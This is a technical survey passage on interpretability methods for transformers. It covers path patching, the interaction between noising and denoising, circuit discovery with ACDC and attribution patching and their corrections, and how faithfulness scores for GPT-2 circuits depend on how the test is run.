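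Authors use "natural indirect effect" in two ways. For a change from the reference to the counterfactual input, Pearl keeps the rest of the model on the reference input, which gives $28 - 12 = 16$. Steen and Vansteelandt keep the rest on the new (counterfactual) input, which gives $39 - 19 = 20$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same formula as Steen and Vansteelandt but start from the counterfactual input, so they get $-16$, Pearl's value with the opposite sign. Readers therefore need to know which input the rest of the model was running on to interpret a published effect.

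Whether an effect counts as pure depends on which input is the baseline. With the counterfactual input as the baseline, denoising gives a path-specific effect and noising adds the interaction to it. Path patching takes the reference input as its baseline, so noising gives the path-specific effect and denoising includes the interaction. Swapping the two inputs does not change the interaction. Noising and denoising are both exact measurements, but they measure a component's effect while the rest of the model runs on different inputs.

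### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction depends on how far the two inputs move the component and its bypass, and on how curved the rest of the network is. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in what the component adds to the residual stream, $\delta_B$ the change in what bypasses it, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the stream at that point into the output. In the four runs, the stream takes four values, which form the corners of a parallelogram $P$. If $\Psi$ is twice continuously differentiable,

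$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\| \max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|,$$

where $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\bar{H}$ is its average over the parallelogram. The proof uses the fact that noising and denoising measure the change in $\Psi$ along opposite sides of the parallelogram. Each change is an integral of the slope, and the difference between the slopes on the two sides is an integral of the curvature. In the example, the second derivative of the square is 2 and the changes are $-2$ and $-1$, so the interaction is $2 \times (-2) \times (-1) = 4$.

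Softmax, layer normalisation and the smooth activation functions common in transformers all meet the differentiability condition. Even without differentiability, the interaction is exactly zero if the change of input leaves the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects on the output of moving the component and moving the bypass add up, as they do whenever $\Psi$ is affine (linear plus a constant) on the parallelogram. The bound allows a large interaction when the change is large, but does not guarantee one.

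This explains an early finding by Vig and colleagues, who got almost the same effects in both directions and assumed there was no interaction. The two sentences in each of their pairs differed by one word, which kept both changes small.

It also explains why transformers that Tracr compiles from hand-written code lack interactions. Tracr gives each variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 such transformers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions below $10^{-5}$ for every component and every pair of inputs. Methods that do well on compiled models, a common benchmark, have therefore hardly been tested on interactions.

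### Two rankings of the same heads

In trained language models, interactions can be large enough to change which heads look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by average natural effect and again by average pure effect, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical.

| Task | Difference between the two inputs | Model | Correlation |
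|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | Year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
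| Later year | Year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The most informative comparison is between the two indirect-object results for GPT-2 small, because they differ only in the counterfactual input. But the correlation counts all heads equally, so a low value may partly come from reshuffling among heads that hardly matter.

The reshuffling affects even the highest-ranked heads. The next table gives the average effects of individual heads on the logit difference over 1,000 sentence pairs, with three unrelated names in the counterfactual input.

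| Head | Group | Pure effect | Interaction | Natural effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by natural effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
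| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.6 copies the correct name, but it seems to harm the task when judged by noising alone. Head 8.6 ranks first by noising, yet seems to do nothing when judged by denoising alone. The natural and pure rankings miss different kinds of heads. The top 26 heads in the natural ranking include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, while the top 26 in the pure ranking include only one of these, head 5.5. The pure ranking puts the four backup heads that behave like name movers between 4th and 12th, while the natural ranking puts them between 15th and 128th.

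These figures come from patching a head's whole output and letting everything after it recompute. The name movers stood out more in Wang and colleagues' trace, which kept the other heads frozen. The figures are also averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across sentence pairs is larger than the size of its mean.

Choosing more similar inputs could reduce interactions, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. When the counterfactual input only swaps the two names, the rankings nearly agree, but all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by natural effect. A name still repeats in the same place, so patching these heads changes little.

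### AND, OR and other relationships

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between needing both of two components and needing only one. These two cases correspond to interactions of opposite sign. Suppose the output depends on components A and B, and is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The effects of A are as follows.

| How A and B combine | Natural effect of A | Pure effect of A | Interaction |
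|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads fit the AND pattern. They supply information about the repeated name that the S-inhibition heads use, and restoring one of them in a sentence without a repeated name has almost no effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of these upstream heads, each head has a smaller effect once the other is set to its counterfactual value.

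A positive interaction can also have other causes. Head 10.7 has a positive interaction too, but it works against the correct answer. Its harmful effect falls by half, from 1.25 to 0.62, when head 8.6 has its counterfactual value.

Negative interactions are equally ambiguous, because a head's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole doesn't show which other heads cause it. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers work, although the negative interactions suggest that the backup heads compensate for them. The fourth, 10.2, does compensate, even though its own interaction is close to zero. Its natural effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers have their counterfactual values.

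### From single components to sets

When several components receive counterfactual values together, they interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the joint effect of a set equals the sum of its members' natural effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. For the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit, there are about 67 million interaction terms.

The individual natural effects of these 26 heads add up to 5.66, and their pure effects add up to 3.51. Giving all 26 heads their counterfactual values together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but doing this to all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with 144 heads than with 26 on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so this is not an artefact of averaging.

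The effects do not add up because the contribution of the 118 heads outside the circuit changes sign depending on whether the circuit is patched. Patching these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help with the task. Once the circuit has been patched, patching them raises the difference by 1.08, so they favor the wrong name.

Interactions can also make individual effects look too small. In another task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence about an event that lasted from one year to another, and should choose an end year later than the start year. The score is the average logit of the later years minus that of the others. Replacing the output of MLP 1 with its average lowers the score by 0.374, and doing the same to MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Replacing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The two MLPs evidently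 do some of the same work, so each partly compensates when only the other is replaced.

### Redundant causes and broken chains

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects such results to old problems in the philosophy of causation. On the counterfactual view, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it, which philosophers call overdetermination. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, and likewise without Billy's, so neither throw counts as a cause on this view.

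If Suzy's rock hits the target first and Billy's would have hit it otherwise, her throw pre-empts his. Billy's rock is then like a backup head, which an experimenter finds only after removing the component that normally performs the function. Overdetermination is harder to discover because removing any single component doesn't indicate where to look.

Mueller suggests that overdetermination could arise in a network if two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum, but concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Contributions in neural networks usually add up at least partly, so each one has some measurable effect. The overlap between MLPs 1 and 2 is partial in this way.

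Each step in a chain can also counterfactually depend on the one before without the last step depending on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker and makes the hiker duck, which saves the hiker's life. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The same thing happened in the small network with −2 as the counterfactual input, where $f_0$ changed what $f_1$ received but squaring removed the difference.

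Even if two edges each matter, the path made of both may not. Inferring that it does is safe under stricter conditions, for instance if the first component affects the output only through the middle one and can make the middle one take any of its possible values. Mueller thinks heads and neurons will rarely meet such conditions, because so many other paths bypass any given component. Path patching avoids the inference by measuring the whole path's effect on the output.

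Measuring only at the output can also leave out the steps that build an important intermediate result. An earlier study of the small model Pythia-70m had found a feature in an attention layer that promotes the next item in a numbered list, but the published circuit showed nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search with this feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit contained a chain of features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Mueller recommends keeping at least some of these local links and treating every edge in a circuit as a claim only about the two nodes it connects.

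### What this means for building a set of paths

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions instead of trying to remove them. They draw a comparison with an epidemiological study in which drinking alcohol seemed to promote a stomach infection in younger people and protect against it in older ones. A single average would hide this difference, which is the most useful part of the result. Similarly, a head's interaction shows how much its measured importance depends on the surroundings in which it is tested.

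This is a good reason to publish both noising and denoising scores. The case for inferring a component's function from its interaction is weaker. The patterns in the indirect-object circuit made sense because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the groups of heads do, and the backup heads show that the obvious interpretation can be wrong. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that other models and tasks may not have such tidy groups, and that measuring interactions does not replace searching over combinations.

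The main danger in choosing paths by their separate scores is discarding those with low scores. If effects added up, the error from leaving out several paths could never exceed the sum of their separate errors, measured as absolute differences. In the example at the start of this section, the separate errors are 16 and 7, which sum to 23, but the joint error is 27. A hundred paths that each look negligible may therefore matter a great deal together.

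Mueller advises patching in both directions and keeping a component if removing it weakens the behaviour or inserting it produces the behaviour. This would catch both head 9.9 and head 8.6. Another precaution is to patch the components already found and then score the rest again, which is how Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads.

Neither precaution is always sufficient. If five identical components determine the output by majority vote, replacing one in a reference run changes nothing, and neither does restoring one in a counterfactual run. Each component's natural effect, pure effect and interaction are therefore zero, as they would be for an irrelevant component. Only a test of the whole discarded set would show that these components matter.

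## The cost of testing paths, and the faster approximations

Testing a whole set of discarded paths takes only a few runs of the model. Choosing which paths to discard takes much more computation, because a transformer has far too many paths to test one by one.

### How many paths a model has

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP. A path either goes through each of these 24 blocks or skips it, which makes $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, paths. If we separate the heads, a path has 13 ways past each attention block (one of 12 heads, or the skip connection) and two ways past each MLP. The count becomes

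$$(13 \times 2)^{12} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{16}.$$

Testing every path once would take about 3,000 years at a million paths per second. Distinguishing a head's query, key and value inputs raises the number of paths to about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$, although the graph then has only about 32,000 edges.

### Why testing one hypothesis is cheap

In the two-layer example, the treeified graph contains $f_0$ twice, once with the reference input 1 and once with the counterfactual input 2. Ordinary runs on the two inputs have already produced both outputs of $f_0$, so the patched run only has to compute $f_1(5)$ and the final sum.

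The same saving applies to large models as long as all unimportant paths share one counterfactual input. If a part of the tree receives only the reference input or only the counterfactual input, its value is already available from the ordinary run on that input. Only components that receive a mixture of the two need to be recomputed. If a hypothesis lists $p$ paths as important, those components all lie on the listed paths, and each path contains at most one head and one MLP per layer. The test therefore takes at most about $p$ forward passes on top of the first two, and fewer if the paths share their later parts. A thousand paths need at most about a thousand extra passes per pair of inputs, even though the full tree has $10^{17}$ branches.

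If every path had a different counterfactual input, almost no computation could be reused. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say path patching takes less compute than causal scrubbing because each test needs only two inputs, while causal scrubbing usually mixes more.

### Why finding a good hypothesis is hard

A search has to choose among sets, and there are too many to try them all, even if they contain only heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which can form about 770 trillion different sets of ten.

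*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) gives strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm can avoid trying them all in the general problem. The paper studies multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units, and one of its problems closely resembles the search for a circuit by patching. Given an input $y$, a set of other inputs and a limit $k$, the task is to find at most $k$ neurons that are enough to preserve the output on $y$. These neurons take their values from the run on $y$, while all other neurons take theirs from the run on one of the other inputs. The output must match the output on $y$ for every input in the set.

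Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known algorithm always finds one in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem remains hard even when restricted to shallow networks or small circuits. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

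Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a more modest goal, and an easy one. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it works and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. The other neurons may be superfluous. The search starts with every neuron taking its value from $y$, so the output is certainly right. It then switches neurons to the other inputs one at a time until the output changes. The neuron that caused the change and those not yet switched form a quasi-minimal circuit.

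These hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They also note that when the inputs are a known, finite set, one can translate the problem into satisfiability, a standard logic problem for which good practical solvers exist.

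### Searching over edges

Most automated methods search over edges instead of paths. One forward pass can test any set of edges, no matter how many paths run through them, because the edges outside the set carry values saved from the counterfactual run.

The drawback is that keeping a set of edges means keeping every path they form. In the indirect-object circuit, two previous-token heads feed four induction heads, which feed four S-inhibition heads, which feed three name movers. Connecting each group fully to the next, and the name movers to the logits, takes 39 edges and creates 96 paths. If each induction head's signal matters through only one of the name movers, one can express this in a path hypothesis but not with these edges, because each S-inhibition head sends the same output to all three name movers.

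A single score per edge also doesn't show at which tokens the edge matters. If an edge helps the behaviour at one token and harms it equally at another, its score summed over tokens is zero. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), Haklay and colleagues score each position separately. To compare sentences of different lengths, they group tokens into spans with the same role, such as the first name. Separating positions increases the number of edges in the graph from 32,000 to roughly 450,000 for the 14-token sentence about Mary and John.

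### ACDC: removing edges from the output backwards

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced the Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) algorithm. It starts with the full graph and tries to remove each edge once.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual inputs and save all activations.
2. Start at the output and work back towards the input. At each component, go through the incoming edges, by default starting with those from the latest layers.
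3. Put the saved counterfactual value on one edge, leaving all previously removed edges on their counterfactual values, and measure the KL divergence from the full model's output.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

On the task of choosing an end year later than the start year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand.

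Because ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place, it detects some redundancy that separate tests miss. Suppose five identical components determine the output by majority vote, and the counterfactual input reverses all their votes. ACDC can remove two of them without any effect, but removing a third changes the output, so it keeps three. Which three it keeps depends only on the order it visits them in. In one published experiment, on induction, the order affected the result.

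The threshold applies to each step separately, so removing $n$ edges could raise the divergence by almost $n\tau$, and even a small threshold does not guarantee a faithful circuit. ACDC's performance also depended on the replacement values. On two small transformers compiled from code, it did poorly with values from other inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. On the indirect-object task, it never recovered the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, and it recovered them with the KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

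ACDC needs one forward pass per edge for every pair of inputs, or about 3.2 million passes for 100 pairs in GPT-2 small. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) says the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of components. That overstates the cost, since ACDC tests each edge once and the number of edges grows only with the square of the number of components. Adolfi and colleagues argue that an algorithm this fast probably can't solve the hard problem of finding a minimal circuit, but they think it does well at finding quasi-minimal ones. That would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary between settings.

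### Removing heads before path patching

Another way to save time is to shrink the model before tracing paths, as Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) do in *APP*. They use an automatic version of the backward trace that Wang and colleagues did by hand. It keeps a sender head if the head's effect exceeds the average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations, between 1 and 2.5. The threshold is slightly higher for heads in early layers. If no head has an effect above a fixed minimum, the trace adds no sender heads for that receiver.

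Andersen and colleagues shorten the trace by first applying a pruning method, normally used to make models smaller. The method scores each head from its weights and activations, without patching, but tends to discard heads that respond only to the detail that differs between the two inputs. Andersen and colleagues therefore compute a second score from the difference between a head's activations on the two inputs. They then run the automatic trace only on the heads selected by either score.

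Across four models and five tasks, this cut the number of heads to search by 56% on average. The whole procedure then took 59.63% to 93.27% less work. That range appears to refer to arithmetic operations, since the largest reported saving is a factor of 14.87, or 93.27%. Running time showed a similar pattern.

The faster search often finds a different circuit. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 large, the full trace selected 193 heads and the accelerated trace selected 92. The pruning step had already removed many of the others, so the later trace could not select them. Averaged over all models and tasks, the accelerated circuits restored 70.42% of the logit difference, compared with 76.00% for the full trace.

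However, the full trace is an imperfect standard. On a pronoun task in GPT-2 large, it selected 73 heads and restored 73.94% of the logit difference. The accelerated search kept 23 of those heads and restored 79.65%. Both versions search only attention heads, which limits their use for tasks such as factual recall, where MLPs matter a lot.

### Attribution patching: estimating every patch at once

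All these methods still run the model separately for every patch they test. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a calculation from the model's gradients. Let $M(a)$ be the output score as a function of one component's output $a$, with everything else that does not depend on $a$ held at its value in the current run. If patching would change $a$ by $\delta$, the exact effect and its first-order estimate are

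$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ measures how fast the score changes with each coordinate of $a$. One forward pass on each of the two inputs gives $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so three passes are enough to estimate every patch.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimated how much computation the method saves on GPT-2 XL. Patching each of the model's 1,200 heads separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four, which makes it 30,000 times faster.

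Syed and colleagues extended the method to edges. They score an edge from A to B by multiplying the change in A's output by the gradient at the point where B reads it. They then average the score's absolute value over prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages. Nanda takes the gradient in the counterfactual run, which estimates denoising, while Syed and colleagues take it in the reference run, which estimates noising.

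In the two-layer example, patching the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ changes the input to $f_1$ from 3 to 5. The slope of $z^2$ at 3 is 6, so the estimate is $6 \times 2 = 12$, while the exact change is 16. With −2 as the counterfactual input, the input to $f_1$ changes from 3 to −3. The estimate is then $6 \times (-6) = -36$, but the exact change is zero because 3 and −3 have the same square.

The first-order estimate for patching several paths into $f_1$ together is always the sum of their separate estimates. With 2 as the counterfactual, the estimate for the path that skips $f_0$ is 6, which brings the estimate for both paths to 18, but patching both changes the output by 27. The method leaves out interactions by construction, so it cannot detect that two components back each other up.

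### When the curve is flat

The approximation fails badly when a nonlinear function is saturated, meaning its output has levelled off. Suppose a head attends to only two positions. Its attention weight on the first is $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the two attention scores. If $z$ is 8 on the reference input and −8 on the counterfactual input, patching lowers the weight from 0.9997 to 0.0003, a change of −0.999. Attribution patching instead multiplies the change in $z$, −16, by the slope at $z = 8$, where the curve is almost flat. The slope there is 0.000335, so the estimate is −0.005, which misses more than 99% of the effect.

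The method can also overestimate. If $z$ starts at 0, where the slope is 0.25, the estimated increase in the weight from raising $z$ to 8 is 2, but the weight can rise by at most 0.5.

Syed and colleagues found an error of this second kind in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. As they moved one edge's value gradually from the reference to the counterfactual, the output rose steeply and then flattened, so the estimate based on the initial slope was too large. Across all edges, exact and estimated scores agreed weakly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and the estimates were on average about twice too large. Running ACDC on the edges kept after screening with these estimates improved the result.

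The KL divergence from the reference output cannot serve as the score when the gradient comes from the reference run. The divergence is at its minimum of zero on that run, so its gradient is also zero and every component gets an estimate of zero.

### Four ways to repair the estimate

Integrated gradients take the average slope over the whole change instead of the slope at the start:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta) \cdot \delta \, dt.$$

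The integral is exact, and a sum over a few intermediate points approximates it. Calculating this sum separately for each component takes a lot of compute, because each component requires its own series of runs.

EAP-IG (Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses the same runs to score all edges. It moves the embedding of the whole input in steps from one input to the other and averages the gradients along the way. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes EAP-IG as a way to find more faithful circuits. EAP-IG does not compute the effect of patching one edge alone, because everything else moves as well. In the two-layer example, the input to $f_1$ goes from 3 to 6, so the average slope is 9 and the edge from $f_0$ gets a score of 18. Noising that edge gives 16 and denoising it gives 20. EAP-IG's score is halfway between these because the method assigns half of the interaction to this edge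 and half to the skip connection.

AtP\* (Kramár et al., 2024) fixes two failures of attribution patching. When the patch changes a query or key, AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the linear approximation only for what follows. This would solve the problem with the two-position head above. The second failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so that a small error in either can hide the component. To address this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass with a different layer's contribution removed each time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

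RelP, by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2025), replaces gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing an output among the inputs that produced it. A typical rule for a nonlinear function uses the ratio of its output to its input instead of its slope. For the attention weight above, this ratio is about 1/8, which gives an estimate of −2. This is twice the true effect, but the head no longer looks irrelevant.

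Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Two backward passes give the extra term without computing the whole matrix. Zhang and Wang stress that $H$ has to describe everything between the component and the output. The curvature of the component's own activation function was a poor substitute. It differed from the full curvature by a factor of 2 to 66, and correcting with it produced errors above 750%.

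If the patch is large, it is split into several steps and the correction is applied at each. If the second derivatives change smoothly along the way, the bound on the remaining error shrinks as the inverse square of the number of steps.

| Estimate | Squaring, input changes from 3 to 5 | Attention weight, $z$ changes from 8 to −8 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 12 | −0.005 |
| Second-order, one step | 16 | −0.048 |
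| Second-order, five steps | 16 | −0.949 |
| Average of five slopes along the change | 16 | −1.051 |
| Exact | 16 | −0.999 |

A single second-order step is exact for the square but nearly useless for the saturated head, because the slope and curvature at $z = 8$ contain almost no information about the drop ahead.

### How close the estimates come to exact patching

Zhang and Wang compared several methods with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest exact effects, they divided the average error by the range of exact effects. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The last two repairs each take ten backward passes per head.

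| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
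| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

The five-step correction works very well for indirect objects in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single second-order step more than doubles the error, and five steps reduce it to only slightly below its original level. On factual recall, every method remains far from the exact effects. The five-step correction and integrated gradients should both approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, yet in Gemma-2-2B they agree closely with each other and both differ from it by 40%. So more steps alone would probably not close the gap.

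The dashes are there because computing integrated gradients for each head would take about 25 GPU-days per task in the larger models, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction. Zhang and Wang left out AtP\* and RelP because these methods score parts of a different size, so the table can't be used to compare them with the other methods. The table uses the single-head version of integrated gradients, not EAP-IG.

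GIM adjusts how gradients flow through attention and normalisation. In tests on single components, it was worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 cases. It is designed to find edges that form a faithful circuit, rather than to measure each component accurately.

These errors can determine whether a circuit includes a head. Head 4.11, one of the previous-token heads in the indirect-object circuit, ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The second-order correction moves it up to 12th.

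To find estimates that need checking, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by that of the first-order estimate. The ratio is 1.32 for head 4.11 and about 8 for the saturated attention weight discussed above. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. This threshold flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those flags were correct. That is good enough for deciding what to measure again, since a false alarm requires only some extra computation.

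### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

One can also measure some of the formula's errors instead of improving the formula. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors of many components on the same prompt tend to have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly and shift the estimates for all unmeasured components by the sample's median error. They use the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

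With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error for MLP neurons by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same running time only on checking the largest estimates. The sample must be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the shift from the components with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

They also tried learning each head's typical error from earlier prompts and using it to correct that head's average effect on new ones. On factual recall, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79%, but on indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. A user would have to check some exact effects on the new prompts to find out whether the correction helped.

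### Attribution graphs in a replacement model

Anthropic's attribution graphs change the model so that contributions add up exactly. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace the MLPs with a transcoder, a wider set of units, called features, trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with only a few active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

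For a particular prompt, the replacement model also freezes the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values in the original model. Wherever the features don't fully reproduce an MLP's output, an error term makes up the difference. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

With these parts frozen, the input to feature $t$ is a plain sum,

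$$z_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $b_t$ is a constant, $a_s$ is the activation of a source $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is a fixed weight. Sources are earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. Each edge in the graph is one term $a_s w_{s \to t}$. Its weight already adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ that run through skip connections and frozen heads without passing through another feature. These path sums are exact, and so is the sum of the edges into each feature.

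Chains through other features are less reliable. An active feature passes on its input unchanged, but below its threshold it outputs zero. Say a feature with a threshold of 1 receives 1.5 from one source and −0.1 from everything else, so it outputs 1.4. The edge implies that halving the first source would lower the output by 0.75, but the input falls to 0.65, so the feature switches off and its output drops by the full 1.4. Sums over longer paths therefore hold only for changes small enough that no feature switches on or off.

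Exact sums in the replacement model don't show that the original model computes its output the same way. The features might reproduce an MLP's output on this prompt through a different computation, and the error terms are unexplained. Freezing the attention weights also removes every effect one component has on where another attends. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph made with frozen attention would omit the central step. To test their graphs, Anthropic's researchers suppress or amplify features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as predicted.

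### Which methods can support a claim

Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses, not for confirming them. At that stage, overlooking an important component is worse than including a useless one, because exact patching of the top candidates will identify the useless one, but nobody will recheck a low-scoring one. First-order estimates suit screening when the patches are small. According to Nanda, they work reasonably well for the outputs of single heads and badly for the whole residual stream. For factual recall, the errors in Zhang and Wang's table are so large that even the top-ranked components need checking. Exact patching of a random sample of low-scoring components would show how much the screening misses.

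Some screening methods do no patching. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) infers a circuit from recorded activations and compares the compute this takes with what EAP-IG takes. Which method needs less compute depends on how many locations in the model are included. A statistical link between two activations doesn't establish that changing one would change the other, so these circuits need an exact test too.

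Even with more accurate scores for single components, a circuit's components still need to be tested together. Zhang and colleagues say that a low error on separate effects does not imply a faithful circuit. ACDC and accelerated path patching use exact patching, but the circuit they return is still a candidate, because the search involves many choices.

To support a claim that certain edges or paths carry a behaviour, the experimenter has to run the original model with the counterfactual input fed to every other edge or path at once, preferably on prompts that the search did not use. For a circuit made of edges, this test takes three forward passes per pair of inputs. That comes to 300 passes for 100 pairs, compared with 3.2 million for an ACDC search on 100 pairs. There is little reason to skip the test, even after the screening method that takes the least compute.

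## How the verdict changes with the choices made in the test

Testing a whole circuit takes only a few forward passes, but different ways of running the test can give the same circuit very different scores. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices an experimenter has to make.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or learned features |
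| What to replace | Nodes, edges or whole paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, noise, or the value on another input |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit leaves out |
| Direction | Counterfactual values into a reference run, or reference values into a counterfactual run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

The result that supports the hypothesis depends on the direction of patching and the set patched. In a reference run, putting counterfactual values into the circuit should destroy the behaviour, while putting them everywhere else should preserve it. In a counterfactual run, putting reference values into the circuit should restore the behaviour, while putting them everywhere else should not. Restoring the circuit's components is a more lenient test than replacing every outside edge, because it lets information from the reference input reach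 the output along edges that the hypothesis omits.

Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. Wang and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages at specified token positions. The ACDC algorithm replaces the values on edges with values from another input, at all positions. A study of how a small model completes Python documentation restored the circuit's heads in a counterfactual run. The studies also measured the output differently, so scores of 87% in one and 90% in another do not show which circuit is better.

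### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the indirect-object circuit using one combination of choices. Miller and colleagues varied three of those choices while keeping the model, task and circuit fixed.

- **Nodes or edges.** Replacing every edge outside the circuit gave substantially higher scores than replacing every head outside it.
- **Averages or another sentence.** Values from a single sentence with three other names gave lower scores than averages over such sentences. The difference was statistically clear for nodes but not for edges.
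- **Positions.** Replacing values at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit leaves out, consistently lowered the score.

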